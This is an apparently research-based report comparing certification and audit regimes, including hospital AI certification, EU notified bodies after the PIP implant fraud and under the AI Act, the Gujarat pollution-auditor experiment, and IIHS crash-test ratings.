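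The first certificate went to Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, which announced it in July. The system describes the review as covering AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. It also says that reviewers trace every tool as in a hospital survey, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). If the reviewers followed individual tools into use on the wards, they did more than read policies, but the value of this tracing would depend on whether they also looked at error records from ordinary weeks.

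In *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, Hughes (2026) quotes the hospital's head of medical informatics as saying that it had been refining its AI governance for years before it received the certificate. This looks like a selection effect, so the certificate probably did little to make the hospital's AI safer.

Large health systems may also find the certificate easier to get, because they can afford specialists to monitor their software. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say they designed the program for small rural clinics as well as major systems. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said in a press release quoted by 24x7 that the earlier guidance aimed to make responsible AI usable in hospitals "no matter their resource level". The list of certified organizations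 will show whether smaller ones are getting the certificate. If most are large systems, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of the certificate from the effect of size, as they did with accreditation.

The Joint Commission already has a competitor in URAC, another accreditor, which awarded its first health care AI accreditations to the companies Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). Organizations may therefore be able to choose the less demanding of two reviews, as hospitals can with accreditors.

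The AI certificate lacks the strongest feature of hospital accreditation. CMS oversees only the programs that accreditors submit for Medicare recognition, so a separate voluntary certificate brings no deemed status and no government recheck. Careless organizations have one less reason to apply, since the certificate gives them no legal relief. But without rechecks, outsiders have no equivalent of the disparity rate to show what the Joint Commission's reviewers missed.

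It is also too early to expect evidence on patients, since the first certificate is only about four months old. But many hospitals use the same commercial AI tools, so researchers could compare how often a tool's errors reach patients at certified and uncertified hospitals, before and after certification. The Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 22,000 health care organizations, could make sharing records of these errors a condition of the certificate.

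## Faulty breast implants with a CE mark, and the EU's checks on AI

In the European Union, a manufacturer goes through a procedure called conformity assessment to show that its product meets EU safety law, and then puts the CE mark on it. For riskier products, the procedure often involves a notified body, a private organization that an EU member state has designated to check products before they are sold. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The EU's AI Act uses the same system for some AI products, so the mistakes that let a French company sell faulty breast implants for years could happen again with AI.

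### How PIP's silicone got past the auditors

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, made silicone gel breast implants. In 2001 it began replacing medical-grade silicone with a cheaper industrial grade. By 2010 it had sold hundreds of thousands of unapproved implants worldwide.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes what EU law required of a notified body for such implants:

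- It audited the quality system, meaning the written procedures for designing, making and inspecting the implants.
- It examined a dossier on the implant's design, manufacture and performance.
- It inspected the manufacturer periodically to make sure that it followed the approved procedures.

None of these tasks included a routine test of finished implants. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class and required a new assessment of existing models by March 2004. That deadline came about three years after the fraud began, and PIP kept selling implants after it.

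An audit of this kind compares a company's written procedures with what its staff show the auditor. It can catch a careless manufacturer, whose records will have gaps, but is much weaker against a dishonest one, which can keep good records of a process it doesn't follow. Advance notice also gives a dishonest manufacturer time to hide the wrong silicone.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman with PIP implants, later argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using an approved silicone. This is plausible because a supplier's invoice is harder to fake than a company's own quality manual. A company willing to deceive its certifier might still have forged invoices, but a laboratory test of implants bought from a clinic would have been harder to cheat.

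The warning came instead from doctors, who began reporting in 2007 that PIP implants ruptured more often than others, according to *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants*. The British regulator also received many complaints of early ruptures, as the case report *Skin deep* describes. In early 2010 the French regulator suspended the sale and use of the implants because their filling was unapproved.

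The implants' shells were also poor, and studies found that they lacked a barrier layer that should have kept the gel in. The evidence that the gel was poisonous is weaker. A British expert group that tested it in 2012 found high levels of certain small silicone molecules but no toxic effects on cells or genes. The best-supported harms are therefore ruptures, the inflammation that follows them, and further surgery. Women with intact implants might also have faced surgery. The Dutch health inspectorate, for example, recommended removing even intact implants.

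### The Schmitt ruling

Schmitt received her implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

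The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But it held that a notified body with evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can stay in force. The court reasoned that without this requirement, the body's duty to withdraw bad certificates "would be a dead letter".

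This gives a certifier little reason to look closely, because one that never reads invoices or tests products will seldom find the evidence that would oblige it to do more. The duty matters more when the evidence comes from outside, such as the doctors' reports of ruptures. The EU court did not decide whether any such evidence had reached TÜV.

Schmitt did better on the purpose of certification, where the court held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. But it left the conditions for compensation to each country's law. Although EU law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, the court held that this did not in itself give patients a right to sue them.

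A certifier's liability for the same failure can therefore depend on where the patient sues. Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, notes that patients have brought many other claims in various countries. French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV.

### What liability does to a certifier's incentives

Liability can make testing products cheaper for a certifier than not testing them. Suppose that testing samples costs a certifier an extra €10,000 per client, and that one client in 1,000 is hiding a fraud the tests would catch. If injured customers cannot sue the certifier, it saves €10,000 per client by not testing and risks only its reputation. If they can sue, and each fraud injures 1,000 people who could each win €40,000, the amount Schmitt claimed, a missed fraud costs the certifier €40 million. That averages €40,000 per client, four times the cost of testing.

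The calculation assumes that a court would blame the certifier for failing to test. If the law requires only announced audits, a certifier can miss the fraud in those audits and owe nothing. Liability therefore improves safety more when the law also specifies what a certifier must check.

Insurance weakens the incentive too, unless the insurer charges careless certifiers more. But without insurance, a certifier might go bankrupt after one large scandal and leave most victims unpaid. Very heavy liability may also make certifiers refuse risky products. The German appeal court was worried about extending TÜV's liability without limit. A legal cap on damages would ease that worry, but a low cap would weaken the incentive again.

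### The 2017 medical device reform

After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits. The Schmitt ruling then left doubt about whether they had to, according to Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

Less than two months after the ruling, the EU adopted a new medical device regulation that removed the doubt. It required notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits and to test samples of devices as part of them. It also set stricter conditions for becoming a notified body and limited certificates to five years before a reassessment.

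These changes address how PIP escaped detection. A manufacturer can't clear out the wrong material before a visit it doesn't expect, and a laboratory test doesn't depend on the manufacturer's records. A company could still keep its illegal production at another site, so testing samples from hospitals or distributors would also help.

The reform also reduced the number of certifiers, and the EU had to postpone deadlines for older devices to avoid shortages. Fewer certifiers may improve safety if the weakest ones left, since manufacturers then have less chance to shop for a lenient one. But a long queue for certification delays new devices that could help patients and keeps devices with old certificates on sale for longer.

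The delays are easier to observe than any gain in safety. Researchers could compare the failure and recall rates of devices with old and new certificates, since both were on sale at the same time. They would have to allow for selection, because manufacturers may have moved their newest or most profitable devices to the new system first.

### Which AI systems need an outside check

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires conformity assessment only for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the act, such as hiring or education, and those in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The table combines the original rules on who assesses what, from the European Commission's *Article 43*, with the EU's 2026 changes.

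| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonized standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Systems for other listed uses, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever must assess the product under its own safety law |
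| AI in vehicles and machinery | Nobody under the AI Act; the laws on those products apply |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

Most of the listed uses therefore need no outside check. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses the software itself, however many people it affects. A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see its reasoning.

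Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe a less obvious gap in the rules for AI in products. This AI counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law already requires a third-party assessment. Those laws sort products by the risks legislators had in mind at the time, so adding an unpredictable AI system may make a product more dangerous without moving it into a stricter category. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees certifiers, so they have a professional interest in stricter certification. But the gap follows from the law's own definition of high-risk.

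The 2026 amendments confirmed that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to go to a notified body. If the product's safety law lets manufacturers rely on harmonized standards instead, they can still do so, provided they also apply harmonized standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

The European Commission can extend outside checks to more of the listed uses without a new act of parliament. Before deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The shortage of these bodies after the medical device reform suggests that their limited number could be a serious obstacle.

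### Harmonized standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be sufficiently accurate and robust for its purpose. Harmonized standards turn such requirements into detailed instructions. The European Commission asks two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and the EU publishes references to the finished ones in its *Official Journal*.

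If a system follows these standards, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standards cover. This presumption of conformity is weaker than deemed compliance because an authority can still show that the system breaks the law. A provider that assesses itself gets the same presumption as one that obtains a certificate from a notified body.

The act does include one case of deemed compliance. A high-risk AI system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

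CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one harmonized standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then. It covers AI providers' quality management systems. TÜV also mainly audited the quality system at PIP, and the old directive likewise required notified bodies to presume that a quality system based on harmonized standards was adequate. A good quality system makes errors less likely, but it doesn't show how often a particular AI system is wrong.

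Until harmonized standards or official specifications exist, every provider of a biometric system must use a notified body. Once the standards are complete, providers that follow them may assess themselves, so finishing the standards could reduce the number of outside checks. Whether that makes people less safe depends on how demanding the standards are and whether providers apply them honestly.

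Companies can send experts to the committees that write the standards. These experts know how AI systems fail, and a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. But the companies benefit from requirements their products already meet. Notified bodies must take part in standards work or keep up with it, according to the European Commission's *Article 31*. A vague standard would be convenient for both companies and notified bodies, since products would pass more easily and the decision to pass them would be easier to defend.

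### What a notified body examines in an AI system

A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the provider's quality management system and the biometric system's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* also gives the body full access, where relevant, to the data the provider used to train and test the system. The body can require more evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests of its own.

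These powers go well beyond what TÜV did at PIP. The main weakness is that the notified body only has to test the system if it is dissatisfied with the provider's results. A dishonest provider will try to submit results that look satisfactory, for example by leaving out the groups of people whose faces the software often confuses. The notified body could discover this from the test data, but only if it checked who was in them.

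A notified body may access the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying that the system meets the requirements and has explained why it needs the model. This rule protects trade secrets. Without access, a certifier can still learn a lot about a facial recognition system, for example, by feeding it images and counting the errors. Access matters more for finding faults that appear only under rare conditions.

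After issuing a certificate, the notified body must carry out periodic audits, in which it may test the system again. The annex does not require unannounced audits.

### Changes after the check

A certificate lasts at most four years for a system on the list of sensitive uses and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*.

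Four years is a long time for software that may change every month, so the rules on changes matter more than the expiry date. Any high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning after sale, its provider can describe expected changes in advance, and those changes then don't count as substantial. A notified body can object to an overly broad description if it does the first assessment, but no outsider has to approve the description if the provider does that assessment itself.

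A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. This should work well for honest providers, including those that switch to a different AI model. But the notified body depends on the provider to report the change, and a company like PIP would have been very unlikely to report its switch to a different silicone.

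### The postponed dates

None of the rules for high-risk AI apply yet. The first were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Rules begin for AI on the list of sensitive uses |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies that assess AI in products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
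| August 2, 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid safety improvements large enough to end the exemption. The effect may be modest for AI, since a company that never updates its product will soon fall behind its competitors.

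The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues instead criticize the assessments for missing risks. Both criticisms could be right, since a provider can spend heavily on documentation while nobody outside the company tests its product.

### How the AI checks compare with those on medical devices

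The table compares the rules that applied to PIP with the 2017 reform and the AI Act's procedure for systems that go to a notified body.

| | Rules during the PIP fraud | Medical devices since the reform | AI Act procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the certifier | No general duty | Samples tested during surprise audits | Required if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory |
| Surprise audits | Allowed | Required | Not required |
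| Certifier's liability to users | National law, with compulsory insurance | National law, with compulsory insurance | Compulsory insurance, but no stated right for users to sue the certifier |
| Role of standards | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity, but most standards are unfinished |

The AI Act's rules on surprise audits are closer to the rules that failed to stop PIP than to the reform that followed. AI in medical devices goes through the device law's procedure, so a notified body must make surprise visits to the maker of higher-risk software that looks for tumors, but need not visit the maker of a facial recognition system unannounced.

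A surprise visit to an office would be less useful for AI than for implants, because an auditor can't tell which model a provider is supplying by looking around. The closest equivalent is for the notified body to test the version customers are using, through an ordinary customer account and without telling the provider, and compare the results with those in the certified documentation. This would also catch a provider that had changed the system without reporting it.

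The 2026 amendments change the certifier's incentives in one small group of cases. When a single company makes both a general-purpose AI model and a system based on it, the European Commission is responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs before sale. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can take the work away immediately if that body performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but a notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission, which reduces its incentive to please the provider.

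This arrangement will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most of the other listed uses allow self-assessment.

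## An experiment in India that changed who pays the auditor

COPPA certifiers, hospital accreditors and notified bodies all earn fees from the firms they assess, but their records can't show how much harm this does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this arrangement with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed the auditors' terms at about half of a group of industrial plants, chosen at random, and then measured how honestly the auditors reported and how much the plants polluted.

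### How the old audits worked

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant in the later trial had to hire a private auditor, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

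The scheme had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

Audit prices suggest that these rules achieved little. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost the auditor roughly 40,000 rupees, or about $800. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some people in the business told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor who took every sample would lose money at these prices, so many auditors probably invented some of their readings. The board gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

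### Readings just below the limit

To learn what the plants really emitted, the researchers paid engineering colleges to do back-checks. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, usually within a few weeks of the auditor's visit.

The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

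Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. True readings can also cluster just below a limit, since plants may save money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, or a captured regulator may set the limit at a level most plants can just meet. But in either case the back-checks would have shown the same cluster, and they did not. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than measuring, even when the true figure would have made the client look better.

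Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors may have reported some of these honestly, because plants knew the dates of the audits in advance but not those of the back-checks. A plant could have run its filters only during the audit. That would not explain why so many readings were just below the limit.

### The new terms

The trial included 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The old rules continued at 240 plants, while the other 233 received a package of changes:

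- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported. The money came from a central pool that the researchers had raised.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
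- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old terms, without warning the auditors that they might. These results did not affect anyone's pay.

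### The effect on reports and pollution

| Measure | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | 5% |

Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, as auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

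Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new terms. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average, and researchers can use it to combine results for pollutants measured in different units. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

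One common measure of water pollution is the oxygen that microbes consume as they break down waste. It averaged 191 milligrams per liter, with a standard deviation of 203, at plants that released wastewater without further treatment. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per liter, which is large but would still leave the average at more than four times the legal limit of 30. J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that emissions fell 28% overall.

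The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board penalized violations. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. It did so over 70% of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit therefore put extreme polluters at much greater risk of a serious penalty than plants slightly over the limit.

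The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old terms had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 0.5% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.14 standard deviations, and when they capped the highest 1%, it fell to 0.11. They had good reason to think the readings were genuine, since the same plants had histories of violations and high levels of other pollutants. They roughly estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive".

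### Which change made the difference?

The trial shows that the package of changes worked, but not how much of the effect came from changing who paid. Plants under the new terms also could no longer choose their auditors, who earned nearly twice the usual fee and faced surprise checks. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new terms had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while reports from the other plants did not jump. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but their timing was not random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

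There is less evidence on back-checks. At plants under the old terms, auditors reported more accurately when a college had recently back-checked one of their other clients. They may have realized they could be caught there too.

Extra income alone is unlikely to explain the result. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms reported differently under each, although a firm's finances were the same whichever kind of plant it visited. Proper measurements also cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the minimal work common under the old system, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. If nobody had been checking, many auditors could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

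Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them. Their reasoning is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

### What extra government inspections achieved

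The same team also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and timed the extra ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers' model implies that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. An earlier version of the study, from 2014, estimated that a random inspection cost a plant about half as much on average as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

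This result does not undermine random back-checks, because even at a clean plant they test whether the auditor told the truth, while an inspector there learns little that helps reduce pollution. But it does suggest that more checks are not enough if they reach firms that have little to fear. The later study also found that the regulator had poor information on plants' pollution, so honest audits could help it decide where to send its inspectors.

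### Garages that compete for customers

Gujarat's reform removed competition for clients. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines the effect of more competition in US vehicle emissions testing, which most state governments leave to private garages.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages to compare those with more competitors to those with fewer. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

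This was not an experiment, and places with many garages may also have newer, cleaner cars. But the second finding makes leniency a more convincing explanation, because it shows that a garage loses more by honestly failing a car when its customers can go elsewhere.

The researchers expected the problem to be worst where garages can't compete freely on price, since leniency is then one of the few ways to attract customers. Copying only part of the Gujarat package could therefore backfire. A fixed fee stops auditors from cutting prices and skipping the work, but if clients can still choose their auditor, auditors may compete by offering easy passes instead. Likewise, approving more COPPA certifiers could lower standards unless someone other than the app company chooses the certifier.

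### What became of the reform

Gujarat adopted part of the package. The board's leaders approved random assignment, back-checks and fixed fees in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organization that helped fund the trial. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the match. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price.

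Under the permanent scheme, the client still pays the auditor but no longer chooses the auditor or the fee. This may be enough to remove most of the pressure on auditors, and it is easier to fund than a pool of research money. However, the trial did not test this arrangement, because it also changed who paid.

Back-checks had still not begun in 2019. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that too little money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could have delayed them. Without back-checks, a plant can still offer its assigned auditor a bribe with little risk that anyone will compare the report with the plant's real emissions.

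Later evidence on the scheme is discouraging. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, examined audit reports on 26 plants and found that some of the pollution data did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated total air emissions, and five of those got them wrong. The board had not raised the missing data with the auditors. The sample was small and, unlike the trial, included power stations and refineries. Mismatches could also arise because pollution varies from day to day. A back-check soon after each audit would help distinguish that variation from false reporting.

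The board also had fewer people to act on what auditors found. The state cut the board's authorized posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, although the number of industrial permits it had issued more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

Two other Indian states considered Gujarat's system but did not adopt it. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that require random assignment of auditors, but the duties they list for auditors also include audits assigned by a project's owner. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and quotes a former head of one board as saying that it is the authorities who must ultimately act on violations.

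### Could the same reform work for software and AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where clients hire them, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Four features of the Gujarat scheme would have to carry over:

| Condition | Gujarat's plants | Software and AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Pollutant per liter or cubic meter | Clear for data leaving an app, harder for the safety of a conversation |
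| A known limit | Set by law for each pollutant | Clear for sending a child's location without consent, absent for how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer |
| Interchangeable auditors | 42 firms in the first year, using standard methods | Plausible for app testing, harder where few people have the skills or access |
| A regulator that acts on reports | Cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial | About two COPPA cases a year |

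Children's apps come closest to meeting these conditions. Two laboratories that test the same version of an app should usually find the same data leaving the phone, so a back-check could expose a certifier that had not tested it. Enforcement is the weak point, although a certifier can also punish a bad result by withdrawing its seal, and an app store can do so by removing the app.

Chatbots are harder to back-check because their answers vary. Suppose a toy gives a dangerous answer to 5% of test questions. An honest auditor who asks 100 questions will usually find between one and nine dangerous answers, and so will an honest back-checker. If one finds three and the other finds eight, both may be honest. If each asks 2,000 questions, both should usually get a rate between 4% and 6%, so a large gap would be much more suspicious. The back-checker would also need to test the same version as the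 auditor. In Gujarat, the back-check typically took place ten days after the audit, and a company could replace a chatbot's version in that time.

Random assignment is also expensive when an auditor needs months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such clients. This would suit complex AI systems, but it would also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly. Payment is easier to change, because a public body could collect a fee from every company and pay the auditors itself. California's 2026 law instead lets AI developers pay their verifiers directly.

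The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, unlike those in most programs for children's apps and AI toys. A plant that refused an audit risked closure, though about three in ten plants still filed no report in a typical year. In a voluntary program, a company assigned a strict auditor could leave. Random assignment would therefore work best where a company can't sell its product without the certificate, as with facial recognition systems that must go to a notified body in the EU.

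## Crash-test ratings run by car insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, crashes new cars in a laboratory and publishes how well each one protects the people inside. A good rating gives the carmaker no legal protection. As in the Gujarat trial, the companies being tested don't choose or pay the tester. IIHS is probably the strongest example of a private program that made a product safer, because researchers have compared its ratings with road deaths.

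### Who pays for the tests

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and car insurers still provide all its funding. An affiliate collects claims data from companies with over 85% of the US market for private car insurance.

Insurers pay for injuries and repairs, so they gain when crashes do less harm. A safer model saves money for every insurer that covers it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the tests alone. Associations let insurers share the cost.

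Insurers' interests don't fully match the public's. For example, IIHS rates systems that prevent low-speed backing crashes, which rarely injure anyone seriously but produce many insurance claims. It does this only as time permits, because it considers saving lives its main job. IIHS also has a reason to show its members that their money is well spent, so its studies of its own ratings warrant caution.

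IIHS buys the cars for its own crash tests from dealers, according to its *About our tests*. A carmaker therefore can't send in a specially strengthened car. IIHS also sets its own testing schedule, which largely avoids adverse selection because it can rate a weak car whose maker would never have applied for a seal.

IIHS can't test everything, so it accepts some of carmakers' own test results. It requires video and sensor data, and occasionally repeats a test in its own laboratory to check the result. Under the policy in IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), a company with no track record with IIHS can submit almost none of its own tests. IIHS destroys the detailed data after it sets the rating, so outsiders can't review a carmaker's test, though they could buy the same model and crash-test it themselves.

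### What the tests measure

IIHS rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test. In the frontal and side tests, engineers measure how far the crash pushes into the cabin and read the sensors in the dummies. They also put greasepaint on the dummies' heads to see what the heads hit. The cars that perform best across several tests earn a Top Safety Pick or Top Safety Pick+ award, which carmakers often advertise.

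The table gives the original version of four tests and IIHS's own estimates of what a good rating is worth.

| Test | Introduced | What happens to the car | Driver's risk in a good-rated car compared with a poor-rated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | Hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its width | 46% lower risk of death in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle |
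| Side | 2003 | A 3,300-pound barrier as high as an SUV's front hits it at 31 mph | 70% lower risk of death in a left-side crash |
| Roof strength | 2009 | A metal plate presses on the roof | 34% lower risk of death or serious injury in a rollover |
| Driver-side small overlap front | 2012 | Hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its width | 12% lower risk of death in any frontal crash |

### Do the ratings predict deaths?

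The side-impact estimate comes from Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*. They counted driver deaths using a federal census of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2009, and estimated the total number of left-side crashes from a national sample of police reports. Every car in the study had side airbags for the head and torso, so the presence of airbags could not explain the results.

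The death rate per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes was 92 in cars rated good, 136 in those rated acceptable, 190 in marginal and 347 in poor. After adjustment for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the risk of death was 70% lower in good-rated cars than in poor ones. Most of the gain came from avoiding the worst cars, since the risk in good-rated cars was only 16% lower than in acceptable ones.

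One possible objection is that cautious people buy well-rated cars. Counting deaths per crash accounts for cautious drivers having fewer crashes, but not for their crashes being milder. The rear-crash results strengthen this objection. Per registered vehicle, people in good-rated cars were also 65% less likely to die in rear crashes, almost as large a difference as the 68% for crashes on their own side of the car. Teoh and Lund reply that a stronger cabin helps in many kinds of crash, and their finding that the rating for the car's structure predicted deaths better than the dummy readings did supports this. Still, the rear-crash figure doesn't account for differences between drivers, and some of the 70% may also reflect who drives which car.

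An earlier IIHS study of frontal crashes dealt with this problem better by looking at head-on collisions between a good-rated and a poor-rated car of a similar type. Both drivers were in the same crash, so a reckless driver could not make one car's crash more severe than the other's. According to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes*, drivers of the good-rated cars were about 74% less likely to die, after adjustment for weight, age, sex and other factors. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 28% to 91%, and the 34% estimate for all crashes between rated vehicles was not statistically significant. IIHS now uses a lower figure, 46%, based on 14 years of crash data.

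The 12% figure for the newer frontal test comes from *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023). A smaller effect makes sense because almost all cars already did well in the first frontal test, and because the estimate covers all frontal crashes, including many that don't resemble the newer test.

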